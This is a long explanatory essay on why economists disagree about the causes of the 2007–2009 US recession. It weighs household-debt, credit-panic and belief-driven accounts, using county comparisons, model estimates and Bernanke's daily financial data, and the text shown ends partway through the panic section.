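# Macroeconomic forecasting and the limits of knowing why recessions happen

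## What happened in 2007–2009, and what explaining a recession means

Macroeconomics is the study of how much whole economies produce, how many people have work, and how fast prices rise. Macroeconomists try to explain past changes in these quantities and to forecast future ones. Recessions, periods when an economy shrinks, matter to both efforts because people lose jobs and income in them, and because a forecast is most useful when it predicts one in advance.

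From December 2007 to June 2009, the United States went through its longest recession since the Second World War. Economists have studied few downturns more closely, but they still disagree about what caused it. In the household-debt account, indebted families cut their spending when house prices fell, and this caused most of the recession. In the panic account, the main cause was a run on short-term funding, which cut off credit. In the tight-money account, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was to blame for letting total dollar spending fall. A smaller group of economists points to oil prices and labour supply. Economists on all sides accept roughly the same list of events, but they disagree about how the events were connected, and sometimes about what it would mean to explain them.

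### How economists define and date a recession

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the usual measure of an economy's size. The notes to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, define it as the value of the goods and services a nation's economy produces, less the value of those it uses up in production. It also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending and net exports. "Real" GDP leaves out the effect of price changes. US statisticians usually give quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would change if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. A fall of 8.5 per cent at an annual rate is therefore a fall of about 2.2 per cent within the quarter.

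American economists use the recession dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks for depth, breadth and duration, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It counted the collapse of early 2020 as a recession, for example, although that lasted only two months. It considers employment, household income apart from government transfers, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights. It also gives equal standing to GDP and gross domestic income, which is the same total reached by adding up what people and firms earn. Newspapers often define a recession instead as two consecutive quarters of falling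 real GDP, a test that the 2001 recession did not meet.

On this definition, a recession is the period in which economic activity falls from a peak to a trough, so an economy can be out of recession and still in bad shape. Some studies use other definitions, such as any year in which output fell, so two counts of the recessions forecasters missed may not refer to the same events.

The dates also arrive late. Since the NBER set up the committee in 1978, its announcements have come between four and 21 months after the turning point. It announced the December 2007 peak a year afterward, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) shows why. Payroll employment had fallen every month since the peak, but the GDP estimates then available showed growth in both the first and second quarters of 2008. The committee conceded that the output data did "not speak clearly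 about the date of a peak" and relied mostly on the monthly series. Statisticians have since revised the first-quarter figure to a decline.

### The events of 2006 to 2009

House building declined first. US home prices had more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, and households' mortgage debt had grown from 61 to 97 per cent of GDP, according to Weinberg in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, a history for the Federal Reserve. Single-family housing starts peaked in January 2006 at an annual rate of 1.82 million and had fallen to a rate of 692,000 by April 2008, according to the Federal Reserve official James Bullard (2008). Starts for all types of home fell from 1.8 million in 2006 to an annual rate of 458,000 in April 2009, according to Haver Analytics. Prices fell too, but estimates of the fall vary with the index and the dates. Rich, in *The Great Recession*, another Federal Reserve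 history, reports a fall of about 30 per cent between mid-2006 and mid-2009. Weinberg, using a federal agency's index, reports a fall of more than a fifth between early 2007 and the spring of 2011.

The rest of the economy kept growing for well over a year. Financial strains appeared in August 2007 in the market for asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that is secured on pools of loans and that borrowers have to keep renewing. Investors grew wary of any paper with exposure to subprime mortgages (mortgages to people with weak credit records), and some stopped renewing. In September 2007 the Federal Reserve started to lower its main interest rate from 5.25 per cent, and within a year the rate had reached 2 per cent. The economy peaked in December 2007.

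The recession that followed was mild at first. JPMorgan Chase took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 with the Federal Reserve's help, and unemployment rose slowly, but according to current data, real GDP was slightly higher in the second quarter of 2008 than at the end of 2007. In September Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. In Brookings' *The housing bubble, the credit crunch, and the Great Recession*, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, reports that job losses averaged 120,000 a month from December 2007 to August 2008 and 670,000 a month from September 2008 to March 2009.

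Real GDP fell at an annual rate of 8.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2008 and 4.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2009. In FRED's current data, output fell by 3.3 per cent over those two quarters and by 3.8 per cent over the whole decline, from the end of 2007 to the spring of 2009, so about six-sevenths of the decline happened in the half-year after Lehman failed. Rich, using data from October 2013, puts the whole decline at 4.3 per cent, and the difference is due entirely to later revisions. The government first estimated the annual rate of decline in the last quarter of 2008 at 3.8 per cent, but soon revised it to 6.2 and then 6.3 per cent, according to a release in FRASER, an archive of economic documents. Anyone judging the recession in January 2009 therefore saw a rate of decline for that quarter less than half the 8.5 per cent in today's data.

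The trough came in June 2009. The committee announced it fifteen months later, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010), but cautioned that it had not concluded that conditions since then had been favourable or that the economy had returned to normal capacity. The recession had lasted 18 months, compared with 16 for the previous post-war record. By the trough, real spending on house building was 47 per cent below its level in early 2007, according to FRED's *Real Private Residential Fixed Investment*. Unemployment rose from 5 per cent at the start of the recession to 10 per cent in October 2009. Output was back at its earlier peak by the end of 2010 on present data, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014.

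### Four questions in one

Economists usually divide a story like this into shocks and propagation. A shock is a change that the analyst treats as coming from outside and does not explain. Propagation is how the shock spreads through spending, credit and employment. The analyst chooses where to draw the line between the two. Economists studying consumer spending in 2008 can treat the fall in house prices as the shock, but those studying the housing boom need to explain that fall.

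Calling something a cause means going further and making a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if that one factor had been different. If falling house prices caused the recession, then with steady house prices there would have been no recession, or a much smaller one. Nobody can observe that other history, so economists have to construct it from comparisons between places or periods, or from a model.

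People who ask what caused the recession may want to know different things, each of which involves a different counterfactual. They may want to know what triggered the downturn, what made it so deep, or why recovery was so slow. They may also want to know what could have prevented it, which includes measures that nobody took, such as stricter supervision of banks or bolder action by the central bank. Such a measure might have prevented the recession even if its absence did not trigger it.

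Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing bust alone would have cut output by 1 per cent, that a fragile funding system alone would have done no harm, and that the two together cut output by 4 per cent. An economist who says the housing bust caused the recession is right in the sense that there would have been no recession without it. An economist who says fragile funding caused most of the recession is also right, in the sense that with sturdier funding the loss would have been 1 per cent instead of 4. Assigning each cause a share of the recession is therefore risky. Output would have been 4 points higher without the housing bust and 3 points higher without the fragility, so the two contributions add up to 7 points, although output fell by only 4.

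Bernanke gives different causes for the recession's start, its severity and the slow recovery. In the Brookings article he calls the housing collapse the "key precipitating event" and an essential cause, but says that the panic it set off made the recession so severe. He attributes the slow recovery to households and firms paying down debt, limited government spending and interest rates that could go no lower. He can therefore agree with much of the household-debt account and still reject its main claim. His remaining disagreement with the economist Paul Krugman, to whom he was replying, is over the recession's depth, which Krugman thinks was mainly due to the damage the housing bust did to demand. In the invented example, this would be a disagreement about whether the 1 per cent should be 1, 2 or 3. That is a question of fact, and clarifying the meaning of "cause" does not answer it.

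### The disagreement in practice

In 2017 the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business put the matter to its standing panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe. It gave them twelve factors and asked them to rate each from 0 to 5 for its importance "in contributing to the 2008 global financial crisis". Across the two panels, according to Chicago Booth's *What Contributed Most to the Financial Crisis?*, flawed regulation and supervision came top with an average of 4.37, underestimated risks came second with 4.04, and fair-value accounting came last with 1.36. The Kent Clark Center, the Booth centre that runs the polls, also publishes every panellist's answers, and the averages and ranges for the 37 Americans who rated the list are these:

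| Factor | US average | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed financial regulation and supervision | 4.3 | 2–5 |
| Underestimated risks of engineered securities | 4.0 | 1–5 |
| Fraud and bad incentives in mortgages | 3.7 | 1–5 |
| Failures of rating agencies | 3.7 | 1–5 |
| Beliefs about house prices | 3.6 | 1–5 |
| Runs on short-term funding | 3.6 | 1–5 |
| Household debt levels | 3.1 | 0–5 |
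| Belief that some banks were too big to fail | 2.7 | 0–5 |
| Government subsidies for mortgages and home owning | 2.4 | 0–5 |
| Savings and investment imbalances | 2.1 | 0–4 |
| Loose monetary policy | 2.0 | 0–5 |
| Fair-value accounting (valuing assets at market prices) | 1.8 | 0–4 |

Individual scores varied widely, even though the averages look like a rough consensus. Ray Fair of Yale gave household debt a 0 and Oliver Hart of Harvard gave it a 5. On funding runs, which are central to the panic account, nine of the Americans gave the top mark, six gave a 1 or a 2, and seven had no opinion.

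Some of this spread probably comes from people answering different questions. Angus Deaton of Princeton said he rated a factor lower if it seemed more a consequence than a cause. Darrell Duffie of Stanford separated causes from responsibilities, and named runs on short-term debt as the most proximate cause. Anil Kashyap of Chicago said his ratings reflected how much time he spent on each factor in his course on financial crises. Judith Chevalier of Yale doubted that anyone could weigh such intertwined factors with much confidence, and the same problem arises when adding up their contributions.

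The poll also asked about the financial crisis, not the recession. An economist who thinks the banking crisis mattered little and household debt did the real damage to jobs could therefore give household debt a low mark. The list of factors was incomplete too. It included loose monetary policy (the view that low interest rates fed the boom) but not tight monetary policy or oil prices. A European panellist complained, in the Kent Clark Center's *Factors Contributing to the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, that the list was tilted towards banking and away from the real economy. The scores are good evidence that leading economists differ about the crisis, but they do little to show which explanation of the recession has the most support.

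Books on the crisis also give conflicting accounts. In *Reading About the Financial Crisis*, Lo (2012) reviewed 21 of them, eleven by academics and the rest by journalists and a former Treasury secretary, and found no single narrative. Even the official inquiry, whose ten members had subpoena powers and interviewed more than 700 witnesses, ended with three different sets of conclusions. Lo, a financial economist at MIT, was more troubled that the writers could not agree on the facts. One dispute was over whether bank chiefs knowingly gambled with other people's money. He cites a study of 95 banks whose chief executives held stock and options worth more than eight times their annual pay, which gave them a strong reason to avoid a crash. He also cites researchers who replied that the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already cashed out hundreds of millions of dollars.

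His best example is a supposed fact that turned out to be wrong. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former senior official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote that a 2004 rule change had let investment banks borrow far more than before. Under the old rule, he said, their debt could not exceed about 12 times their net capital. The *New York Times* picked up the story that October and reported that leverage at Bear Stearns had risen to 33 to 1. The jump from 12 to 33 seemed to show that the rule change was to blame for the crisis, and restoring the old rule seemed the obvious remedy. Several eminent people, including Joseph Stiglitz, Alan Blinder, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, repeated the claim.

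But the SEC had not loosened any limit on leverage in 2004, as Erik Sirri, who then held Pickard's old post, said in a speech in April 2009. The 12-to-1 figure was an early-warning level within a test that covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to the large firms. They came under a different test, which tied their capital to what their customers owed them and had allowed high leverage all along. Government auditors found that three of the four big investment banks they examined had assets of at least 28 times their equity at the end of 1998, a higher ratio than the same three had in 2006. The numbers were in the firms' public accounts when the newspaper stories ran. Lo suspects that people accepted the claim because it fitted so well with what they already believed, and he notes that the *Times* had not printed a correction by October 2011.

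The leverage was still dangerous. A 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out a firm whose assets are 33 times its equity, and that was as true in 1998 as in 2007. But this evidence undermines the claim that the investment banks would have entered the crisis with much less debt if the SEC had left its rule alone in 2004.

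## The case that household debt and falling house prices caused it

The economists Atif Mian of Princeton and Amir Sufi of Chicago have done the most to develop the household-debt account. They argue that the trouble began when lenders made mortgages much easier to get between 2002 and 2006. House prices rose in response, especially where the terrain left little room to build. Owners borrowed 25 to 30 cents against every extra dollar of house value, according to Mian and Sufi (2011), in *What Explains High Unemployment?*, and total household debt doubled from $7 trillion in 2001 to $14 trillion in 2007.

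Households still owed the same amount after house prices fell. Suppose a family has a $200,000 house and a $160,000 mortgage, which leaves $40,000 in equity. A 10 per cent fall in the price wipes out half of that equity, while a family with the same house and no mortgage loses only a tenth. The indebted family has more reason to cut its spending and less chance of borrowing instead. Mian and Sufi report that spending did fall most among households with little wealth and large mortgages. Businesses that lost customers then laid off workers.

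Lower spending by debtors would not obviously cause unemployment, because interest rates should fall until savers and firms spend enough to make up the difference. In the theoretical models that Mian and Sufi rely on, this fails because the central bank cannot cut interest rates much below zero, and in some of them also because wages and prices adjust slowly. So even on its own terms, the account requires both household debt and a central bank that could not, or did not, offset the fall in spending.

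### The comparison between counties

National figures cannot easily show that falling house prices caused job losses, because a weakening economy also pushes house prices down. Mian and Sufi therefore compared counties. Between 2006 and 2010, house prices fell by almost 30 per cent in the tenth of counties with the most household debt relative to income in 2006, and did not fall in the tenth with the least. Between 2007 and 2009, spending on durable goods such as cars fell by 20 percentage points more in the high-debt group, and other spending by 10 points more. Mian and Sufi (2016) later found the same pattern across US zip codes, which are smaller than counties.

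Job losses are harder to trace than spending cuts, because people often buy things made elsewhere. When Californians stop eating out and buying cars, the waiters who lose their jobs are in California, but the car workers may be in Texas. Economists call the waiters' jobs non-tradable, because the customers have to be nearby, and the car workers' jobs tradable. If indebted households caused the job losses, non-tradable jobs should have disappeared mainly in high-debt counties, and tradable jobs at about the same rate everywhere.

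To test this, Mian and Sufi used a census of workplaces taken each March and compared 2007 with 2009. They classed shops and restaurants, which had about 20 per cent of all jobs, as non-tradable. They classed an industry as tradable if its imports and exports came to at least $10,000 per worker or $500 million in total, and these industries had another 11 per cent of jobs. They put construction and property in a separate group so that the collapse in house building would not distort the comparison. They left most other services unclassified.

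The results matched the prediction closely. The estimates imply that a county with low debt (1.5 times income, lower than in nine-tenths of counties) lost 0.3 per cent of its non-tradable jobs, while a county with high debt (3.8 times income) lost 5.1 per cent. For tradable jobs, the implied loss is 11.6 per cent in both. The same split appeared within the car industry, where dealers shed staff mainly in high-debt counties and factories shed staff all over the country. The pattern also held when Mian and Sufi instead classed the industries spread most evenly across the country as non-tradable and those clustered in a few places as tradable.

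High-debt counties might have lost jobs because of some other difference from the rest. They had larger construction sectors, for instance, and unemployed builders also spend less at restaurants. Mian and Sufi therefore used only the differences in debt that they could predict from how hard it is to build in each area. Where building is hard, house prices rose more and owners borrowed more, but the construction sector was no larger than elsewhere. The link between debt and local job losses was just as strong in this comparison.

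They also considered two rival explanations. One was that businesses everywhere had stopped hiring because they were uncertain about the future, but in its simple form that would not produce such large differences between counties. The other was that banks in areas with falling house prices had cut off credit to local firms. If so, they argued, small employers should have suffered most, but the link with household debt was stronger among large workplaces. This second test is weakened by the fact that the census records the size of each workplace, not of the company that owns it, and a small shop may belong to a large chain. The test also covers only differences in credit between counties, so it cannot measure the effect of a panic that hit the whole country.

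### The claim of four million jobs

The comparison is good evidence that household debt and falling house prices caused job losses in the places they hit hardest. To estimate how much of the national loss they explained, Mian and Sufi used the low-debt county described above as a baseline. They attributed to the housing shock only the non-tradable jobs that other counties lost beyond the baseline rate, a total of 760,000. They then divided by the non-tradable share of employment, just under a fifth, to get 3.92 million jobs across all industries, or 65 per cent of the 6.05 million that disappeared in their data.

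The second step in effect assumes that every industry lost the same percentage of its jobs to the housing shock as shops and restaurants did. For that to hold, households must have cut all kinds of spending by the same percentage, and employers in every industry must have responded alike to lost sales. Mian and Sufi thought the result was probably too low, because households cut back more on durable goods than on groceries. The share rose to 73 per cent when the baseline was a county with even less debt, and fell to 59 per cent when they assumed the shock had no effect on exports.

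The abstract of a 2012 NBER version, *What explains high unemployment?*, still included the 65 per cent figure. In the abstract of the published *Econometrica* article, *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?*, Mian and Sufi (2014) write that the decline in households' housing wealth "played a significant role" in the loss of jobs, but give no national number or percentage. The abstract does report the difference between counties, which the data support most directly.

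### From counties to the nation

An invented example shows why the national figure is so much harder to establish. Two counties have the same number of jobs. One, hit hard by the housing bust, loses 8 per cent of them, while the other, where house prices hardly moved, loses 3 per cent. The comparison links the 5-point gap to housing, but it doesn't explain the 3 per cent that both counties lost. A credit-market panic or a central bank mistake could have caused that loss. So could housing, if people in the hard-hit county stopped buying what the other county makes. The central bank may also have cut interest rates because of the bust, and so saved jobs in the lightly hit county that other forces would have destroyed.

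Each of these stories fits the same two numbers, but they give housing very different shares of the total:

| Source of the shared loss | Jobs lost to housing, hard-hit county | Jobs lost to housing, lightly hit county | Housing's share of all jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panic, costing both counties 3% | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Housing, through lost trade between counties | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| A panic costing both 4%, less jobs saved by rate cuts | 4% | 1% gained | 27% |

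Economists call this the missing-intercept problem, after the term in an equation that holds whatever all the counties have in common. In his lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, the economist Benjamin Moll sets out the algebra for government spending and lists Mian and Sufi's work among many other cases. Applied to housing, it looks like this:

*job loss in a county* = *a* + *b* × *(housing loss in that county)* + *c* × *(average housing loss in the nation)*

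Comparing counties measures *b*, the effect of being hit harder than other places. The effect of a nationwide bust is *b* + *c*, where *c* is the effect of the national average fall in housing wealth. That average is the same for every county, so comparing them can't measure *c*. Suppose housing wealth fell by 20 per cent in the hard-hit county and not at all in the other, an average of 10 per cent. Then *b* is 0.25 in all three rows of the table, while *c* is 0, 0.3 or −0.1. Trade between counties makes *c* positive. Interest rate cuts make it negative, as do workers and firms moving to places with better conditions.

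Wolf (2019) points out that regional figures are harder to scale up to the whole economy than figures for individual households, because they already include local knock-on effects. For example, a waiter who is laid off when local households cut back also spends less in the same county.

Mian and Sufi tried to deal with this difficulty by subtracting the loss in a baseline county, which removed any loss common to all counties. They could then call their total an underestimate, provided that the housing shock had not created jobs in the baseline county, and they were reassured that non-tradable employment there had fallen by 0.6 per cent. But that figure combines the effects of all causes. A small fall is consistent with the housing shock having no effect there, but also with rate cuts saving many jobs while a panic destroyed slightly more. Tradable jobs fell by a uniform 11.6 per cent, as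 the household-debt account predicts, but a national panic or a slump in world trade would also produce a uniform loss.

Shops and restaurants in low-debt counties lost almost no jobs, which supports Mian and Sufi's argument. Any rival explanation has to account for why a national shock that eliminated millions of jobs had so little effect on those businesses. Car dealers in low-debt counties also lost few jobs, even though most people buy cars on credit. This is evidence against the possible explanation that a credit panic mainly hits goods people buy on credit.

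### Other estimates of the national share

Moll doubts that the problem has a general solution, and says economists have to add assumptions about how a country's regions affect one another. Two groups have done so for this recession, with different assumptions.

*The Channels of Financial Distress During the Great Recession* (Gertler and Gilchrist, 2019) tracks quarterly employment in every state from 1990 to 2012. States where house prices fell by less than 20 per cent had about half the country's jobs, and they lost a significant number of them. From the second quarter of 2008 until the trough, employment fell at a roughly similar rate in states with large, medium and small housing busts, so a large part of the loss was common to all three groups.

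To explain the shared part, they used the order of events. They measured banking distress by the extra interest that financial companies paid on their bonds, after allowing for the risk of default, and assumed that a sudden rise in distress takes at least a quarter to affect employment or house prices. On that assumption, falling house prices account for nearly all the shortfall in employment up to the end of 2008, about six percentage points. Banking distress added another five points by early 2010. Without that distress, the recession would have been half as deep at its worst and the recovery much faster, which fits Bernanke's view that the panic made the recession so severe.

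Some of Gertler and Gilchrist's findings support Mian and Sufi. They estimate that a nationwide fall in house prices eliminates, on average, more than three times as many jobs as the local effects alone would suggest, because it also reduces demand for tradable goods. In the equation above, *c* would be positive and large. But they also find that only about half the effect of house prices came through indebted households, with the rest coming through other channels such as construction. Household debt itself would then explain roughly a quarter of the shortfall at the trough. This division depends on where one draws the line between shock and propagation. Gertler and Gilchrist accept that falling house prices led to the mortgage defaults that weakened the banks, but their method attributes the resulting job losses to banking distress.

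*Household Leverage and the Recession* (Jones, Midrigan and Philippon, 2022) estimates how much of the recession came from changes in how much households could borrow against their homes. It uses a model of many regions that trade with one another and share a central bank, fitted to both state and national data. When these changes were the only shocks in the model, they reproduced 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between states in employment and spending from 2002 to 2010. They explained only 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points of the 7 per cent fall in national employment between 2007 and 2010.

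The low end of that range applies if the central bank could cut interest rates as far as it needed to, and the high end if it could do nothing once rates reached zero. Even at the high end, tighter household credit accounts for no more than a quarter of the lost jobs, because households paid down their debts slowly and the drag on spending built up over several years. Tighter credit mattered much more for the recovery. At the end of 2012 employment was still 6.2 per cent below its 2007 level, and tighter credit accounted for between 1.3 and 4.8 points of the gap.

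The two studies measured different things, so this result does not refute the 65 per cent figure. Jones and colleagues studied what happened because households could no longer borrow as much. They acknowledge leaving out any drop in spending simply because people were poorer, which their model would treat as a change in people's taste for saving. They also left out any damage to banks from household defaults. Their result does contradict the narrower claim that most of the initial collapse in jobs happened because lenders forced households to cut their debts.

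### Who borrowed during the boom

Mian and Sufi also hold that a growing supply of credit pushed house prices up in the first place. Their main evidence, from a study published in 2009, was that mortgage lending had stopped growing in line with incomes and had grown fastest in zip codes where incomes were growing slowly. If lenders had been responding to borrowers' better prospects, lending would have grown fastest where incomes were growing quickly.

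Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2015) disputed this in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*. They found that mortgage lending for house purchases increased at all levels of income, and that people on middle and high incomes took out most of it by value even at the peak of the boom. Those borrowers also made up a much larger share of defaults than in earlier years. People with low credit scores still defaulted at higher rates, but the rate rose proportionally more, by four or five times, among people who rarely default. Adelino and colleagues interpreted this as a crisis of expectations, in which buyers and lenders counted on rising prices and buyers defaulted once prices fell.

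Part of the disagreement was over how to measure credit. Suppose banks make 100 mortgages of $100,000 each in a neighbourhood one year, and 150 of the same size a few years later. Total lending has grown by half, but each borrower has taken on the same amount of debt. Adelino and colleagues measured the number of mortgages and their average size separately. They found that average size had grown faster where incomes grew faster, as one would expect in normal times, and that only the number of mortgages had grown faster where incomes lagged.

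Mian and Sufi replied within weeks that borrowers or lenders had inflated many of the incomes stated on mortgage applications. *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply*, an account of the reply by the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that credit grew faster where incomes grew more slowly when incomes were taken from tax records, but that the relationship reversed when they were taken from the applications. Adelino and colleagues had taken the reversed relationship to mean that well-paid people were buying homes in poor areas. The gap between the two income measures was widest in areas with low credit scores and in areas where few mortgages met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee home loans. The credit scores of people moving into the areas where credit was growing had also fallen, which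 is hard to reconcile with an influx of well-paid people.

In a rejoinder that July, Adelino and colleagues agreed that fraud had occurred but denied that it explained their results. The link between average mortgage size and income growth was also positive with tax records. It was about as strong in places where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had backed most of the loans as in places where they had backed few, and it held when the researchers dropped the zip codes with the most suspicious incomes. They added that Mian and Sufi's credit bureau figures, published in a second reply, also showed debt rising across most of the range of credit scores.

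The rejoinder shows convincingly that borrowing rose broadly and that the crisis was not mainly one of poor people with subprime loans. It is weaker evidence against the credit-supply view as a whole. If lenders begin to accept people they used to turn away, the number of mortgages rises but their size need not, and the number did rise where incomes lagged, although Adelino and colleagues attribute this to faster buying and selling of houses. Lenders could also have relaxed their terms for everyone, which would have raised borrowing at every level of income.

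Counties where house prices collapsed lost more jobs, whether the boom came from easy credit or from optimism. The cause matters for prevention, because stricter lending rules would have stopped the boom only if credit was driving it.

### Beliefs about house prices

Kaplan, Mitman and Violante offer the most thorough alternative, though they accept part of Mian and Sufi's argument. In *The Housing Boom and Bust* (2019), a set of questions and answers about their research, they explain that they repeated the regional comparison with different data on spending and house prices and got the same result. They estimate that the loss of housing wealth directly reduced spending by about 4 per cent, roughly half the actual decline, and that this was enough to set off the recession. But they reject the claims that credit caused the boom and bust in house prices and that families cut back because lenders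 forced them to.

They start from the premise that loosening a borrowing limit changes behaviour only if many people want to borrow more than it allows. Before the boom, the typical homeowner owed about 35 per cent of the value of the house, and fewer than a tenth owed more than 90 per cent. Most owners could therefore already have moved somewhere bigger if they had wanted to. Renters often could not get a mortgage, but they could rent a home of the size they needed. When credit became easier, many renters bought homes similar to the ones they had rented, which raised the number of homeowners without adding much to the total demand for housing.

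The bust worked the same way in reverse. Families that kept up their payments cut their spending because they were poorer, which economists call a wealth effect. They did not have to cut it, since most American mortgages have a fixed rate and run for 30 years, and a lender cannot demand early repayment when the house loses value.

*The Housing Boom and Bust* (Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, 2020) presents the full model, in which households of different ages and incomes can rent, buy, refinance or default. Incomes, credit conditions and beliefs about future housing demand can all change from outside the model. When all three improve and then reverse, the model reproduces the main features of the boom and bust. When only credit changes, house prices barely move. Changes in beliefs account for nearly all of the movement in prices, although the model needs easier credit to explain why home ownership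 and foreclosures rose. Lenders share buyers' beliefs, so when they expect prices to rise they also lend more cheaply to risky borrowers. The boom could therefore have caused a surge in subprime lending, rather than the other way around.

The two sides therefore disagree about policy. If excessive debt held spending down, forgiving some of it should have helped a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues simulated a programme that reduced the debts of more than a quarter of homeowners with mortgages, two years into the bust. Foreclosures fell sharply, but house prices and spending collapsed almost as far as they did without the programme, and spending was only slightly higher during the recovery.

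The model's weakness is that it does not explain why people became optimistic around 2000 and lost that optimism a few years later. Kaplan and colleagues chose a shift in beliefs that would reproduce the path of house prices. They acknowledge that direct evidence on beliefs is scarce, though some of it is telling. Managers who worked in mortgage finance did not sell their own homes during the boom. Analysts at investment banks correctly estimated how much their firms would lose if house prices collapsed, but thought a collapse extremely unlikely.

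In *Drivers of the Great Housing Boom-Bust* (2018), Josue Cox and Sydney Ludvigson found that credit conditions explained much of the quarterly variation in house price growth and also helped to predict it. Measures of beliefs were somewhat related to current price growth but did little to predict future growth. This counts against the view that beliefs alone drove house prices, but it does not establish that credit was the cause, because lenders who expect prices to rise will relax their terms beforehand.

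In *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom* (2025), the Federal Reserve economist Jacobson combines the two explanations. People in the model form their views of future house prices from what they observe. When credit loosens and prices rise, they gradually raise their expectations, and their optimism pushes prices up further. The model accounts for the size and timing of the boom without any unexplained change in how much people want housing. If the boom worked this way, stricter lending would have restrained optimism as well as borrowing, and an experiment that changes credit while holding beliefs fixed will understate the importance of credit.

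## The case that a panic in credit markets caused it

House prices had been falling for about two years before output collapsed in the autumn of 2008. Economists who blame a panic in credit markets think this delay needs explaining. They argue that the housing bust alone would have caused a moderate recession, and that output collapsed because investors who had been lending to banks and other financial firms for days or weeks at a time suddenly refused to renew the loans.

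### How a run on wholesale funding works

Banks make loans that take years to repay, but they finance them partly with money they may have to return the next day. Most small depositors have little reason to panic, because the government insures their accounts. But by 2007, many lenders also depended on wholesale funding, which is large-scale, uninsured borrowing from institutions such as money market funds. Some of this was commercial paper, and much of the rest was repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm borrows cash against securities and gets them back when it repays, often a day later.

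The economist Gary Gorton and his co-authors have explained why investors lent so readily. They call this kind of debt "information-insensitive" because its value stays the same in almost any circumstances (Bernanke, 2018, *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*). Someone who lends $95 overnight against $100 of securities doesn't need to know what the securities contain, as long as they won't lose more than 5 per cent of their value. Nobody has to pay for research, and the debt is easy to sell because the next buyer doesn't need to do any either.

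This works until bad news makes lenders doubt that the collateral is good enough. They then have to examine thousands of underlying loans, which they lack the expertise to do, or accept a risk they never meant to take. Most find it easier to let the loan expire and keep their cash, even if they have no evidence that their own collateral is bad.

Suppose a securities dealer holds $100 million of bonds, having borrowed $98 million against them and put up the other $2 million itself. Traders call the 2 per cent gap a haircut. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20 per cent, the dealer's $2 million can support only $10 million of bonds, and it has to sell the other $90 million. When many dealers sell at once, prices fall. A 2 per cent fall wipes out the dealer's own money and gives other lenders a reason to raise their haircuts too.

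The run began in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could not value the subprime assets in some of its funds. In Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*, Bernanke explains that investors came to distrust almost all securities backed by private credit because financial firms had combined subprime mortgages with other loans in complicated securities. After Lehman failed, a money market fund that held its commercial paper could no longer repay investors in full, and investors pulled out of similar funds. In the part of the repo market where dealers borrow directly from one another, lenders raised haircuts, accepted fewer kinds of collateral and shortened their loans. Bernanke cites an estimate that total debt vulnerable to runs fell from about 80 to 60 per cent of GDP during the crisis.

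Commercial banks had steadier funding, but the run affected them too. Many had promised to support the vehicles that issued asset-backed commercial paper, and had to replace the vehicles' funding as it disappeared. Companies also drew on their existing bank credit lines because they wanted cash in hand.

### Why sound borrowers pay more

Bernanke uses the external finance premium to explain how such a run harms the rest of the economy. This is the difference between the full cost of borrowing and the return on a safe asset such as a US Treasury bond. If Treasury bonds pay 2 per cent and a company pays 5 per cent in total to borrow, the premium is 3 percentage points. The premium covers the lender's costs of checking and monitoring the borrower, and the risk of default.

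In a panic, the specialists who normally do this checking lose their funding. They sell the loans they hold and stop making new ones. The investors who buy the loans are worse at judging them and demand a higher return. The company in the example might now have to pay 8 per cent, although its business is as sound as before.

The premium also depends on the borrower's finances. A homeowner with little equity is riskier to lend to, so falling house prices raise the premium for households even if lenders are healthy. One can therefore describe much of the household-debt account in terms of this premium. The two accounts differ on whether borrowers' troubles or lenders' troubles were the main reason credit became scarce and expensive.

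Economists also disagree about what starts a run. In a 1983 model, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that even a sound bank can suffer one if each depositor expects the others to withdraw. Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago, commenting on Bernanke's study, replied that in later models runs arise from real weaknesses, and that financial firms had clearly taken on too much debt and risk before 2007. Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki combine the two ideas in a model where a run becomes possible only once banks' capital falls below a threshold. On that view, mortgage losses made a panic possible, but its timing and size also depended on other things. If the losses had made a panic inevitable, it would be hard to treat the panic as a separate cause.

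### Bernanke's test with daily financial data

Bernanke tried to measure the panic separately from the housing bust. He collected 75 daily series from 2006 to 2012, in four groups: 17 on housing and mortgages, 15 on short-term funding, 22 on credit other than mortgages, and 21 on the solvency of large banks. Most were interest rate gaps, share prices or the cost of insuring against default.

He then used factor analysis, which summarises many series that move together in a few uncorrelated series, called factors. Four factors captured 85 per cent of the variation. The procedure did not use his grouping of the series, but the first three factors closely matched the housing, non-mortgage credit and funding groups, with correlations above 0.9. The fourth had a correlation of only 0.40 with bank solvency, because investors' view of the banks mostly followed the housing factor.

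Bernanke called funding and non-mortgage credit the panic factors, and housing and bank solvency the balance-sheet factors. The housing factor was dominant until mid-2007. The funding factor rose after the BNP Paribas announcement and spiked after Lehman failed, and then the non-mortgage credit factor was dominant until early 2009.

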